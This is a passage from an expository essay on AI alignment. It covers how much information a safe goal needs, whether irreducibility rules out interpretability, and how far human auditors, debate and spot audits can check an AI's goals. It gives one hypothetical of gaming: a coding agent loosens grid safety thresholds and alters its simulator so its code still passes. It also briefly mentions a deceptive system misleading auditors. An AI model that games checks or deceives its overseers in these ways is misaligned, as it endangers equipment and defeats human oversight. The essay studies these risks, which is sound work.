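The same three researchers later calculated how much information about people's preferences a goal must contain to be safe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider a very capable agent with a fixed goal that judges only outcomes. Their lower bound has the form

information ≥ D / p.

Here p is the highest chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one outcome if it tries. D measures the gap between the level of value that counts as safe and the level an agent would reach by pursuing an arbitrary goal. If those levels are 0.5 and 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is also one in a billion, the goal needs at least 2.3 billion bits.

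The theorem assumes that the agent can learn nothing about the value of one outcome from the value of another. Under this assumption, people's values have no more pattern than the random function of 20 bits. Real values have more structure, since someone who dislikes one flood will probably dislike most floods. A second version of the theorem allows groups of outcomes with equal value, but the groups' values must still be independent.

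The bound counts all the information about people's preferences that shapes the goal. If that includes the human writing a language model learns from, the model may already have most of the information. Developers could then need to add only a short pointer to it, even if the bound is correct.

### Approximate goals that do no harm

An incomplete goal is harmless if the system can't affect what the goal omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the omitted attributes stay constant, the score on a suitable goal based on the others rises only when people's utility rises. An incomplete goal is also harmless if people would give up the omitted attribute anyway. In another of Neth's examples, utility is x + 2y and both attributes take the same resources per unit, so an AI that maximises y alone does exactly what people would choose.

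People can also replace the goal as circumstances change, provided the AI lets them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that an AI can make steady improvements if its goal covers the attributes that currently matter most, it wastes no resources, and it changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up. Neth objects that choosing those attributes requires people to measure the things they left out of the goal because they couldn't measure them.

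Limiting how hard a system optimises also helps. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, an agent that optimises weakly enough can do better than one that does nothing useful, even if its goal contains very little information. For language models, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) finds that the effect of errors in the reward grows exponentially as training lets the model move further from its starting point.

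Cross and colleagues suggest using a quantiliser, which picks at random from the best few options instead of always taking the top one, as a maximiser does. If a railway has a million possible settings and the system wrongly rates one that causes a crash as the best, a maximiser chooses that setting every time. A quantiliser that picks from the top 1% chooses it about once in ten thousand decisions. This is still too often for a railway, and the quantiliser also gives up some of the benefit of finding the best setting.

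### Showing that an omission is safe

An explanation can safely omit a detail if the claim it supports would be true whatever the detail was. For example, the function with the safety switch would never output yes while the switch was off, whatever its random part was. An explanation of why it never does so can therefore omit the details of the random part.

Researchers could test a network in a similar way, by letting an adversary choose the activity outside the circuit and checking whether the claim still holds. This would be stricter than Gao's circuit test, which uses averages that can hide a rare and dangerous combination of that activity. Few broad claims about current language models would be likely to pass, because so many parts of a network can affect its output. The test would be fairer if the adversary could choose only activity that some real input could produce, but researchers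 would then have to work out which activity that is.

Where no such guarantee is available, tests can focus on cases where an omission would matter. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proposes judging a system by several requirements, each with its own threshold and test situations. For example, a self-driving car might have to imitate human drivers on ordinary roads and avoid collisions in hazardous situations, however rare. Doing better than required on ordinary roads would not make up for collisions.

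Suppose one driving situation in 10,000 is hazardous, and a detail missing from the explanation causes a crash in 1% of hazardous situations. That is one crash per million situations, so random testing again needs about 3 million situations for a 95% chance of seeing a crash. Testers who use only hazardous situations need about 300, but they have to know which situations are hazardous.

To show that a goal can safely leave something out, the evidence has to establish that the system can't sacrifice it to meet the goal. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid and earns rewards for preventing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. An auditor who read this goal could see that it doesn't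 mention protecting the equipment. To show that the omission was safe, the operators would have to prevent the agent from changing the thresholds or the simulator, and then show that it couldn't reduce outages in any other way that endangered the equipment. A more capable agent is more likely to find a way that the operators haven't considered.

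## Does computational irreducibility rule out useful explanations?

An explanation can safely leave out detail only if a shorter account of the system exists. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), the physicist Stephen Wolfram argues that there may be no shorter account of much of what neural networks do. He bases this on computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome much faster than by running it step by step.

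### Five rows of a cellular automaton

The standard examples are cellular automata like those on which Finzi and colleagues tested language models, with each cell either black (1) or white (0). A cell and its two neighbours have eight possible colourings, so eight bits specify a rule completely, and there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Wolfram numbers them by reading the eight bits as a binary number. Rule 30 is 00011110:

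| Left, centre and right cells | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next colour of the centre cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

From a single black cell in an endless white row, it produces this pattern:

```
Step 0        1
Step 1       111
Step 2      11001
Step 3     1101111
Step 4    110010001
```

Under rule 30, the middle cell goes 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, with no obvious pattern. Rule 254 turns a cell black unless it and both its neighbours were white. This produces a solid triangle with 2t + 1 black cells in the row after t steps, so anyone can describe the millionth row without working out the earlier ones. For rule 30, the obvious method is to work out all million rows, which takes about a trillion cell updates.

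Proving that no faster method exists is much harder. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, note that even the definition of irreducibility is loose, because it isn't always clear how to compare running times on different kinds of machine. Wolfram's claim that most complex-looking automata are irreducible is a hypothesis based on numerical experiments. When Israeli and Goldenfeld wrote, they knew of a proof for only one of the 256 rules, rule 110. It can carry out any computation that a computer can, so no algorithm can answer every question about its future, such as whether a given pattern will ever die out. But this result covers unlimited time and all possible starting rows, so it doesn't show that a particular run of a thousand steps has no shortcut.

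### Wolfram's argument about training

Wolfram studied machine learning with rule arrays, which are grids where each position holds one of two automaton rules. Training switches the rule at one random position at a time and keeps any change that doesn't make the result worse. In one task, the pattern that grows from a single black cell had to survive for exactly 50 steps. Training easily found solutions, and different random sequences of changes led to different ones, most of which looked as if they just happened to work. A person can solve the task by putting one copy of the second rule in the right place, but training doesn't normally find this solution.

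Arrays that compute logical functions gave a similar result. An engineer can write such a function as a formula and lay it out on a grid, and people can follow how the resulting array works. The arrays that training found were smaller and looked random.

Wolfram concludes that training draws on a vast range of complicated computations and keeps those whose results match what people want, rather than building mechanisms as an engineer would. He compares this to building a wall from stones that were lying around. The stones fit together, but the only explanation for the wall's pattern is that those stones were available. Likewise, someone could trace every step of a network's computation and still have no higher-level account of why it works. He thinks that forcing training to produce understandable networks would remove the irreducible computation that makes training so successful.

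Wolfram expects trained systems to be irreducible but doesn't prove that they are. He also says that every irreducible system contains "pockets" of reducibility where shortcuts do work. The smooth curve of a large network's error during training may be one example. He leaves open whether people can use these regularities to learn what they care about, such as how the network processes information.

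Wolfram's models are limited evidence about large networks. The survival task has only one starting row, and a logical function of three inputs has only eight cases, all of which he used in training, so neither task rewards a method that also works on new cases. The training procedure also matters. When Wolfram started from a uniform grid and always made the best available change, he got a simple, mechanical solution to the survival task, but the same procedure got stuck on the harder task of learning a numerical function.

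### Unpredictable does not mean long

Rule 30 takes eight bits to state, and specifying its trillionth row takes only about 40 more, for the number of steps. Like AlphaZero, the row has a short description even if nobody can produce it quickly. Conversely, a random function of 20 bits takes about a million bits to state, but anyone with the table can look up an answer in one step. Irreducibility therefore limits forecasting, but it doesn't by itself make a goal's description long.

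Suppose a system can choose the starting row of the cellular automaton rule 30, and its goal is to make the middle cell black at step one trillion. A person can understand this goal in seconds. But if rule 30 is irreducible, nobody can tell whether a given starting row achieves it without doing about as much work as running the automaton.

Knowing a system's goal can make its behaviour easier to forecast. People can't predict every move of a strong chess program without doing a similar amount of computation, but they can predict that it will beat a beginner, because they know that its goal is to win and that it plays well. A statement of the goal is a coarse description of the system's behaviour, and it can be accurate even if the individual steps are computationally irreducible. It stops being useful if the system is incompetent or if people have misunderstood the goal.

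Irreducibility is also less of a problem for a single run of a network. A network with a hundred layers finishes after a hundred rounds of arithmetic, so anyone who wants its answer to a particular question can run it. The difficulty is with inputs nobody has tried, and with agents that act for a long time in a world that responds to them.

### Predictable at a coarser scale

Physicists face a similar problem, because much of nature may be irreducible. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld reply that people rarely need to know a system's exact state. To test this, they grouped an automaton's cells into blocks of N and gave each block a single colour. They then looked for a rule that the blocks would follow. If f is the original rule, P turns a row of cells into a row of coloured blocks, and g is the coarse rule, they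 required

P(fᴺ(a)) = g(P(a)) for every row a.

Running the automaton for N steps and then discarding detail must give the same result as discarding the detail first and applying the coarse rule once.

Rule 146 looks random when viewed cell by cell. It makes a cell black if the cell and both its neighbours were black, or if one neighbour was the only black cell of the three. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of three and coloured a block black only if all its cells were black. Under rule 146, three black cells in a row can come only from five in a row one step earlier, seven two steps earlier and nine three steps earlier. Those nine cells are the block and its two neighbouring blocks, so a block is black after three steps exactly when all three blocks were black before. The blocks therefore follow rule 128, which is easy to predict. For example, a solid stretch of 300 black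 cells with white cells at both ends shrinks by one cell at each end per step and is gone after 150 steps, whatever happens around it.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse versions of 240 of the 256 rules. They found none for rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, or for the variants of each that swap left with right or black with white. They didn't know whether these rules have coarse versions, but suspected that a search with more computing power would find them. There are 65,534 ways to colour blocks of four cells black or white, excluding the two that make every block the same colour, and about four billion ways for blocks of five.

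The count of 240 includes many rules that were already simple, and some coarse versions discard almost no detail or almost all of it. One coarse version of rule 110, the proven case, merges only two of the 64 possible six-cell blocks. Another colours a five-cell block black if it is 01010 and white otherwise. Every block is white after one coarse step, because rule 110 can never produce 01010.

Israeli and Goldenfeld call this second version trivial, and it is trivial as physics. But it has the form of a useful safety claim, that a particular pattern will never appear in a process nobody can forecast in general. Five adjacent cells depend only on the seven cells above them, so checking all 128 possible rows of seven cells proves the claim for all time.

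Some claims of this kind hold even for rule 30. Black spreads by at most one cell per step, so a cell 1,001 places from the starting cell stays white for the first thousand steps. From the first step on, the two leftmost cells of the pattern are always black, because the neighbourhoods 001, 010 and 011 all produce a black cell.

Averages can also be predictable when details are not, as with the gas in a box. But an average is less helpful to an auditor who is worried about one rare disaster and needs a bound.

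An irreducible network might also have a predictable part, and understanding that part might be enough to support a safety claim. Israeli and Goldenfeld describe an automaton with two tracks, one following rule 110 and the other following rule 128. The whole automaton is irreducible, but the second track is predictable on its own. This works because the tracks don't affect each other, which is rarely true of the parts of a network.

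Another reason not to apply the automaton results directly to networks is that they may depend on structure that networks lack. With blocks of two cells, about a third of the 256 rules had a two-colour coarse version, compared with only about one in 16 million four-colour automata picked at random. Israeli and Goldenfeld attribute the difference to structure, since one short rule generates everything the blocks do. A network has a separate weight for each of a vast number of connections, so it will have comparable structure only if its design or training creates it.

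People would also have to find the right blocks. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) observe that interpretability researchers typically choose a level of description arbitrarily, for instance because earlier studies used it. Neuroscientists made progress on how the brain divides speech into segments by ignoring the detailed wiring and studying the rhythms of groups of neurons. They knew what to look for because they already had a theory of what the brain needed to compute.

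### Explanatory Optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, conjecture that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise, given as much time as they need and the help of notes, tools and good explanations. This Principle of Explanatory Optimism is close to the opposite of Wolfram's view. Its strong form covers everything important to a system's behaviour, and its weak form covers most of it. The principle would be false if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts", which no translation could make intelligible to humans.

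Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue that the principle is true, but ask others to prove or refute it. That would require stating it more precisely, because it applies only to systems within some "explanatory complexity class", which they leave undefined. They think the kind of interpretability research they describe can succeed only if at least the weak form holds.

Their account of generalisation gives the principle some indirect support. They argue that a network can do well on new data only by picking up regularities in its training data, and that regularities are what make data compressible. A network trained on randomly assigned labels may memorise them, but they contain no regularities it could apply to new data.

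A lucky fit to the training cases isn't enough to explain a network's accuracy on new ones. Suppose a function has 20 yes-or-no inputs, and training uses 1,000 of the 1,048,576 possible cases. A function picked at random from all those that fit the training cases would be right about half the time on the rest. A network that is right on 99% of the rest must share structure with the function it is learning. This is evidence against the crudest reading of "happens to work", but Wolfram could reply that people may still be unable to understand the shared structure.

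The direct evidence is mixed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite studies that found genuine algorithms inside networks, but they accept that other networks memorise answers or use collections of faulty rules of thumb. Grandmasters have also learned new concepts from AlphaZero, which supports the principle. These successes show that people can understand some of what networks learn, but there are too few of them to show that people could understand most of it.

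Ayonrinde and Jaburi also compare the principle to the fact that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other. But a person with enough time and paper can carry out every step of rule 30, or of a language model, without finding a shortcut. The principle answers Wolfram only if it guarantees explanations much shorter than the computation, and being able to simulate a computation doesn't guarantee that.

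The two views may each be right about different parts of a network. If Wolfram is right about some part, it behaves well only because training discarded versions that behaved badly. That is reason to expect good behaviour on inputs like those in training, but not on others, so an auditor should worry most about that part. ARC's no-coincidence principle is in effect the conjecture that there is usually a structural reason for the good behaviour as well.

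### A circuit can exist and still be hard to find

Even if a network has a short explanation, people may be unable to find it. A circuit is a set of neurons that reproduces a network's output without the rest of the network. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that finding a circuit below a given size is NP-hard, even if it has to match the network on only one input. So no known method is fast for every network, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Matching the network on all inputs is harder still. The search remains hard even if the network is shallow or the circuit only has to be close to the smallest.

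The search is hard partly because components can cancel each other out. Suppose a circuit outputs x₂ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₁, where ⊕ means "exactly one of the two is true". Removing either copy of x₁ changes the output, but removing both leaves it correct. A search that removes one component at a time would therefore keep all three terms. Trying every combination soon becomes impractical, since even 60 neurons have about 10¹⁸ subsets.

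Adolfi and colleagues also found an easier version of the task, in which the circuit must reproduce the output and contain at least one neuron known to be essential. The whole network works and an empty one doesn't, so removing neurons in a fixed order must break the output at some point. Repeatedly halving the search range finds such a point in about 20 tests for a million neurons. But the resulting circuit may contain many neurons that contribute nothing. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that existing automated methods are mostly suited to finding such circuits, which would help explain why results often fail outside the test data.

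These are worst-case results, so they don't rule out fast methods for trained networks. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have structure that makes the search easier, but say the evidence so far is against it.

More recent results are encouraging for small networks. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) searched for circuits in image-recognition networks using a verifier, a program that can prove statements about a network over a continuous range of inputs. They compared circuits tested only on sampled inputs with circuits the verifier had proved would stay close to the full network throughout the range.

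| Images | Components in sampled circuit | Sampled circuits that held throughout the range | Components in proved circuit | Time to find proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

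Sampling took less than a second but usually gave a circuit that failed somewhere in the range. The proved circuits were only slightly larger. In some runs of another experiment, the circuit's size equalled a lower limit that Hadad and colleagues had calculated, so no smaller circuit could have met their conditions. Worst-case hardness evidently didn't prevent the method from working here, but these networks are tiny, and verifiers can't yet handle the most advanced models.

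A small circuit may also be hard to read. Hadad and colleagues note that researchers generally consider smaller circuits more interpretable. But the smallest arrays Wolfram found for computing rule 30 have no obvious structure, and the version people can follow is considerably larger. So someone could find the smallest circuit for a behaviour and still not have an explanation of it.

### What would count as evidence

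Failed attempts to explain a network can't prove that it is irreducible, because the next attempt might succeed. But a good explanation refutes the claim of irreducibility for the behaviour it covers.

Researchers could look for such explanations by applying Israeli and Goldenfeld's condition to networks. They would summarise the activity at layer 10 in a few variables, use a short rule to predict the same variables at layer 20, and compare the prediction with the network's real activity. They would repeat this on new inputs and after altering the activity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly require an explanation to match a network's activity at each layer as well as its final output. If summaries that take little compute passed this test for most of what a network does well, Wolfram would be wrong about that network, but if they passed for only a few behaviours, researchers would have found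 the pockets he expects.

The best evidence for Wolfram's view would be that short descriptions of a network hardly became more accurate as researchers added variables, until a description took about as much computation to run as the network itself. To rule out a fault in their tools, researchers would first have to test them on networks built around known algorithms, some readable and some as erratic as rule 30. It would be weaker evidence if networks trained on the same task from different random starts were equally accurate but worked in unrelated ways, as Wolfram's arrays did, because each network might still be readable.

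An audit of goals mainly needs to establish what the system is aiming at. Suppose an agent finds its way through mazes, and researchers think they can read its destination from its internal activity. They could then predict where it will end up without working out its route. If these predictions stayed accurate in larger mazes, where routes are harder to forecast, irreducibility in the route-finding wouldn't matter to the audit. It would matter if researchers could learn the destination only by letting the agent run to the end.

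## How much can people take in and check?

Even if researchers find a short and accurate account of a system's goal, someone still has to read it, understand it and notice anything wrong. People check information far more slowly than they take it in. Psychologists and neuroscientists have measured how fast people take in information, and software engineers have measured how fast people can check it.

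### Ten bits per second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second. They work out how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, ignoring differences that don't matter to the task, such as how hard a typist hits the keys. A skilled typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second.

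Tasks that need little movement give similar figures. A Rubik's cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and a record-holding solver studied one for 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded. That is 65 bits in 5.5 seconds, or about 12 bits per second. Zheng and Meister also collected these rates:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Following spoken English | 13 |
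| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |

Speech carries about 39 bits per second when measured as a sequence of sounds but about 13 when measured as a sequence of words, according to estimates cited in *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025). For reading, 28 bits per second is about 340 words a minute, at one bit per character. People can follow a text at that speed, but they couldn't repeat most of it afterwards.

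Critics mostly question what the estimate of 10 bits per second covers. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the rate would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, but found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) notes that existing estimates come from people using their natural bodies and a fixed interface, so they don't show what people could do with a different interface. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) measured a narrower ability, selecting what reaches the conscious mind, and got only 3 to 4 bits per second.

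Zheng and Meister consider whether people absorb much more than they can report. They cite an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes and their brains adapted. The kittens saw orientations within a range of about 40 degrees instead of 180, so even perfect adaptation required only log₂(180/40) ≈ 2 bits. Even if people do absorb more than they can report, an auditor has to judge consciously and give reasons, so 10 bits per second is a sensible starting point.

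### One network, 120 lifetimes

At 10 bits per second for 16 hours a day, a person who lives for 80 years takes in

10 × 57,600 × 365 × 80 ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁰ bits,

or about two gigabytes.

How much a network contains is harder to establish. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on controlled sets of facts, such as "USA, capital, Washington D.C.", and found that the models could store at most 2 bits per parameter. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random data, which has no patterns to learn, and measured about 3.6 bits per parameter. Both figures measure how much a model can memorise, so a real network might contain fewer facts. Neither figure measures skills.

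A trillion parameters at 2 bits each hold 2 × 10¹² bits, which a person would need about 120 lifetimes to take in. At 3.6 bits each, it would take more than 200 lifetimes. Carlsmith's million-parameter concept would take about 56 hours at 2 bits per parameter, and a 50-bit pointer would take five seconds.

The brain might have room for two trillion bits, which is 250 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister calculate that its synapses could hold at most 50 terabytes, though they consider this a vast overestimate. But they estimate that a person would acquire less than four gigabytes in a hundred years, even if they never slept.

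### Prior knowledge and compression

These estimates are too pessimistic if the auditor can predict much of what the network contains. Typists slow down sharply when they copy random characters, because their knowledge of English no longer helps. Likewise, an auditor who recognises a sorting algorithm in a network doesn't need to take in every weight that implements it. The relevant quantity is the network's description length conditional on what the auditor already knows.

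Expertise also changes how much people can think about at once. The psychologist George Miller estimated in 1956 that working memory holds about seven items. As *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) recounts, later research found that people fit more information into each item as they gain expertise. A chess master may remember a castled king, its rook and three pawns as one item, while a beginner has to remember five separate pieces.

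Knowing what to expect can make people overlook what is unusual. A reader who knows a phrase well may not notice that a word is missing. Similarly, an auditor who recognises a sorting algorithm could miss the one exception that a person or the training process had added to it.

### Careful checking is slower than reading

Software engineers have studied this problem since the 1970s, when IBM introduced formal code inspections, in which a small group reads a program to look for errors. Inspectors find fewer errors when they read faster, according to measurements compiled in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007). Basili and Perricone's inspectors found errors in 1.6% of lines at 50 lines an hour but in 0.6% at 200. In Russell's data, the share fell from 3.7% at 150 lines an hour to 0.8% at 750.

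*The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020) reports that programmers at one organisation found 14% of defects when reviewing their own code at over 700 lines an hour, while colleagues reviewing at just over 200 lines an hour found 68%. Speed may not explain the whole gap, because people may be worse at seeing their own mistakes.

The best inspection rate for documents is about one 300-word page an hour, according to *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016). That is about 0.4 bits per second by Zheng and Meister's conversion. At this rate, a million-parameter concept would take over 1,300 hours to check instead of 56, or about eight months of full-time work. A 20,000-word document describing the goal that developers want would take 67 hours to check, although someone could read it in under an hour and a half. Bare numbers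 would probably be slower to check than prose.

Errors in a goal can also come from how its concepts combine. A goal built from 20 concepts contains 190 pairs that might conflict, and nobody can keep all 20 concepts in mind at once without grouping some of them into larger units.

Most code review today is less formal than IBM's inspections. *The End of Code Review* (2026) cites a study at Microsoft which concluded that reviews there mostly don't catch deep errors of logic. The main benefits of the reviews were that colleagues learned about the code and the code became easier to maintain. A competent reader's approval is therefore weak evidence that a system has no deep flaw.

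### Many readers or a few samples

A large enough team could take in a whole network. At 10 bits per second each, about 29,000 people working full time could read 2 × 10¹² bits in a year. But each would know only a tiny part, and a dangerous goal might appear only in how the parts work together. There are about 420 million pairs among 29,000 parts.

Adding a person to a small team can increase the number of errors found by more than that person would find alone. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), an article on checking financial spreadsheets, cites Weller's analysis of more than 6,000 code inspections, in which teams of four found 29% to 108% more errors than teams of three. If inspectors worked independently and were equally good, a fourth would add at most a third. Discussion may account for the rest, or the larger teams may have inspected code with more errors. The article also estimates that even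 several rounds of inspection find only about 90% of errors, so extra readers may still miss an important one.

Random spot checks save far more work, but they detect common problems much better than rare ones. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes them for AI companies, where AI now writes most new code. It quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Under the proposal, independent auditors would pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If nobody could explain an important part, the company would have to pause any release that depended on it.

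To have a 99% chance of catching at least one failure, auditors need to check 17 randomly chosen pieces of work if a quarter of all pieces would fail, 44 if a tenth would, 90 if a twentieth would, and about 46,000 if one in 10,000 would.

These audits also wouldn't require anyone to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, because nobody in the industry can reliably do so. Passing an audit would show that people understood how they had built a system, which is useful for tracing mistakes, but they might still not know what goal it had learned.

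### Assistants that summarise or debate

An AI could read everything and tell the auditor what matters, but the auditor would then have to trust its summary. Debate is meant to reduce the need for that trust. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge, often a person, decides between them.

In theory, the judge of a debate has very little to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers any yes-or-no question that a circuit of s logic gates can answer. One debater writes down the output of every gate. The other either accepts this or points to a gate whose output doesn't follow from its two inputs. The judge reads the gate's address, which takes log₂(s) bits, and three more bits for the two inputs and the output. For a trillion gates, the total is about 43 bits, which would take roughly four seconds to read at Zheng and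 Meister's rate.

The proof assumes that an honest debater can always find the faulty gate. In practice, a long argument may contain a flaw that neither debater can locate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addresses this problem with a protocol that divides the argument into steps and requires human judgement on only a few of them.

People can also get an easy step wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that formal work on debate treats human judgements as correct by definition. It proposes instead measuring how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If these error rates are 20% and 10%, a false claim survives one round at most 30% of the time and five independent rounds at most 0.24%. But if the person misunderstands the check in the same way every time, about one false claim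 in ten could still get through.

Experiments with people show modest gains in accuracy from debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a series of experiments with 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half of the participants started with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, and combining several judges' votes with weights raised it from 45.8% to 65.3%.

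The improvement from debate is encouraging, but 57.6% accuracy is only slightly better than chance. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but their statistical test does not support this (p = 1.0).

They also tested a setup closer to an ordinary assistant, in which a single AI argued for one of the answers and judges could question it. Accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change. Since the AI sometimes argued for the false answer, judges evidently couldn't tell when to believe it. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found a similar pattern with claims about COVID-19. Debate improved people's accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, while a single AI adviser slightly reduced it.

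Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI has had mixed results. In Rahman and colleagues' study, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for people. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. When similar judges discussed a case together, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than they corrected wrong ones.

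Someone also has to check the assistant. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, who says there is really no choice but to have another copy of a model read the first one's output. If both copies miss the same problems, the second adds little. Adding a person doesn't necessarily help either. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a review of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

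*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) argues that human oversight is one of the stages of checking, so people have to establish how reliable it is. Developers could do this by secretly adding known errors to an assistant's summaries and counting how many the auditors catch. But every checker needs another checker unless some final step is simple enough to trust, as with machine-checked proofs. Nobody has yet reduced the claim that a goal is good to steps that simple.

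### Teaching people a machine's concepts

People would depend less on assistants if they could learn a system's concepts themselves. Computer scientists have a demanding test of this, called ultra-strong machine learning. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains that a system passes if its explanations make people better at a task than they could become by studying alone.

The four grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts came close to passing such a test. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the published version of that study, reports their scores on chess puzzles in which the correct answer was AlphaZero's move.

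| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the grandmasters solved 25% of the puzzles before and 47% after. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. In one puzzle for a concept that a grandmaster apparently learned, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop to provoke a pawn move that slightly exposes the enemy king, which makes it worth sacrificing the queen several moves later. In a puzzle for a concept that another grandmaster didn't learn, AlphaZero keeps gaining space when most players would try to win back a lost pawn.

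The experiment had no control group that studied without AlphaZero's help, and the researchers accept that the exercise may simply have prompted the players to look for more unusual moves. The results also don't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers filtered the concepts before the study. They discarded 97.6% of the candidates, keeping only those on which an earlier version of AlphaZero rarely chose the same move as the final version, and then removed 27.1% of the rest for not being new enough.

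The grandmasters had no labels or verbal explanations to learn from, and the researchers warn that their own descriptions may not fully capture the concepts. An auditor might similarly learn to predict a system's choices without being able to say what is wrong with those choices.

Language models can explain themselves in words, but teaching people well is harder. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) compared people who taught themselves a strategy for choosing informative examples with people who had explanations from a language model or an expert. Participants practised on electrical circuits, then tried the strategy in two related subjects. The model's explanations were not yet good enough to teach the strategy. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests having a model track what the user knows and adapt its explanations over a conversation.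 This might help an auditor learn faster, but a deceptive system could use what it knows about the auditor to mislead them.

Some concepts may need new words. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues added invented words to Google's small open model Gemma-3-4B. They trained only the numbers that represent each new word, using examples of a type of answer, such as a flattering or very short one. On average, using the word in a request moved the model's answers 92% of the way from its usual behaviour to the examples.

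They then asked the model what each word meant and replaced the word in the request with the model's explanation. A second model compiled long descriptions from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire. On average, these descriptions closed 83% of the gap, while the first one-word synonym closed only 25%. The explanations sometimes failed, as when the examples overused the word "like". The invented word reproduced the habit fully, but the long description closed only 32% of the gap.

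An explanation can also affect a model as intended without making sense to a person. For a word trained on single-sentence answers, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, even though the synonym had looked like a mistake. The same request had a similar effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model. So a description can pass Hewitt and colleagues' test without helping an auditor.

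People had also chosen most of these concepts and already understood them. The closest to a machine's own concept was "an answer that Gemini finds more probable than a reference answer". Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when given a word trained to represent them, compared with 28% when given only a few examples. Hewitt acknowledges in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* that nobody yet knows when a model can describe what it has learned. To find out whether new words help auditors, researchers would have to teach people the words and test whether those people predict the model's behaviour better.

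### Measuring the limit for auditors

None of these figures measures how long a goal can be before people can no longer check it. The most direct way to measure this would be to give auditors written goals ranging from a few sentences to several books, half of which contain one serious flaw each. Some flaws should be in a single sentence, and others should arise only when two distant passages conflict. The result would be the greatest length at which auditors find, say, 95% of the flaws in a fixed time without rejecting many sound goals. To show with 95% confidence that their detection rate at a given length was above 95%, they would have to find 59 flaws in a row.

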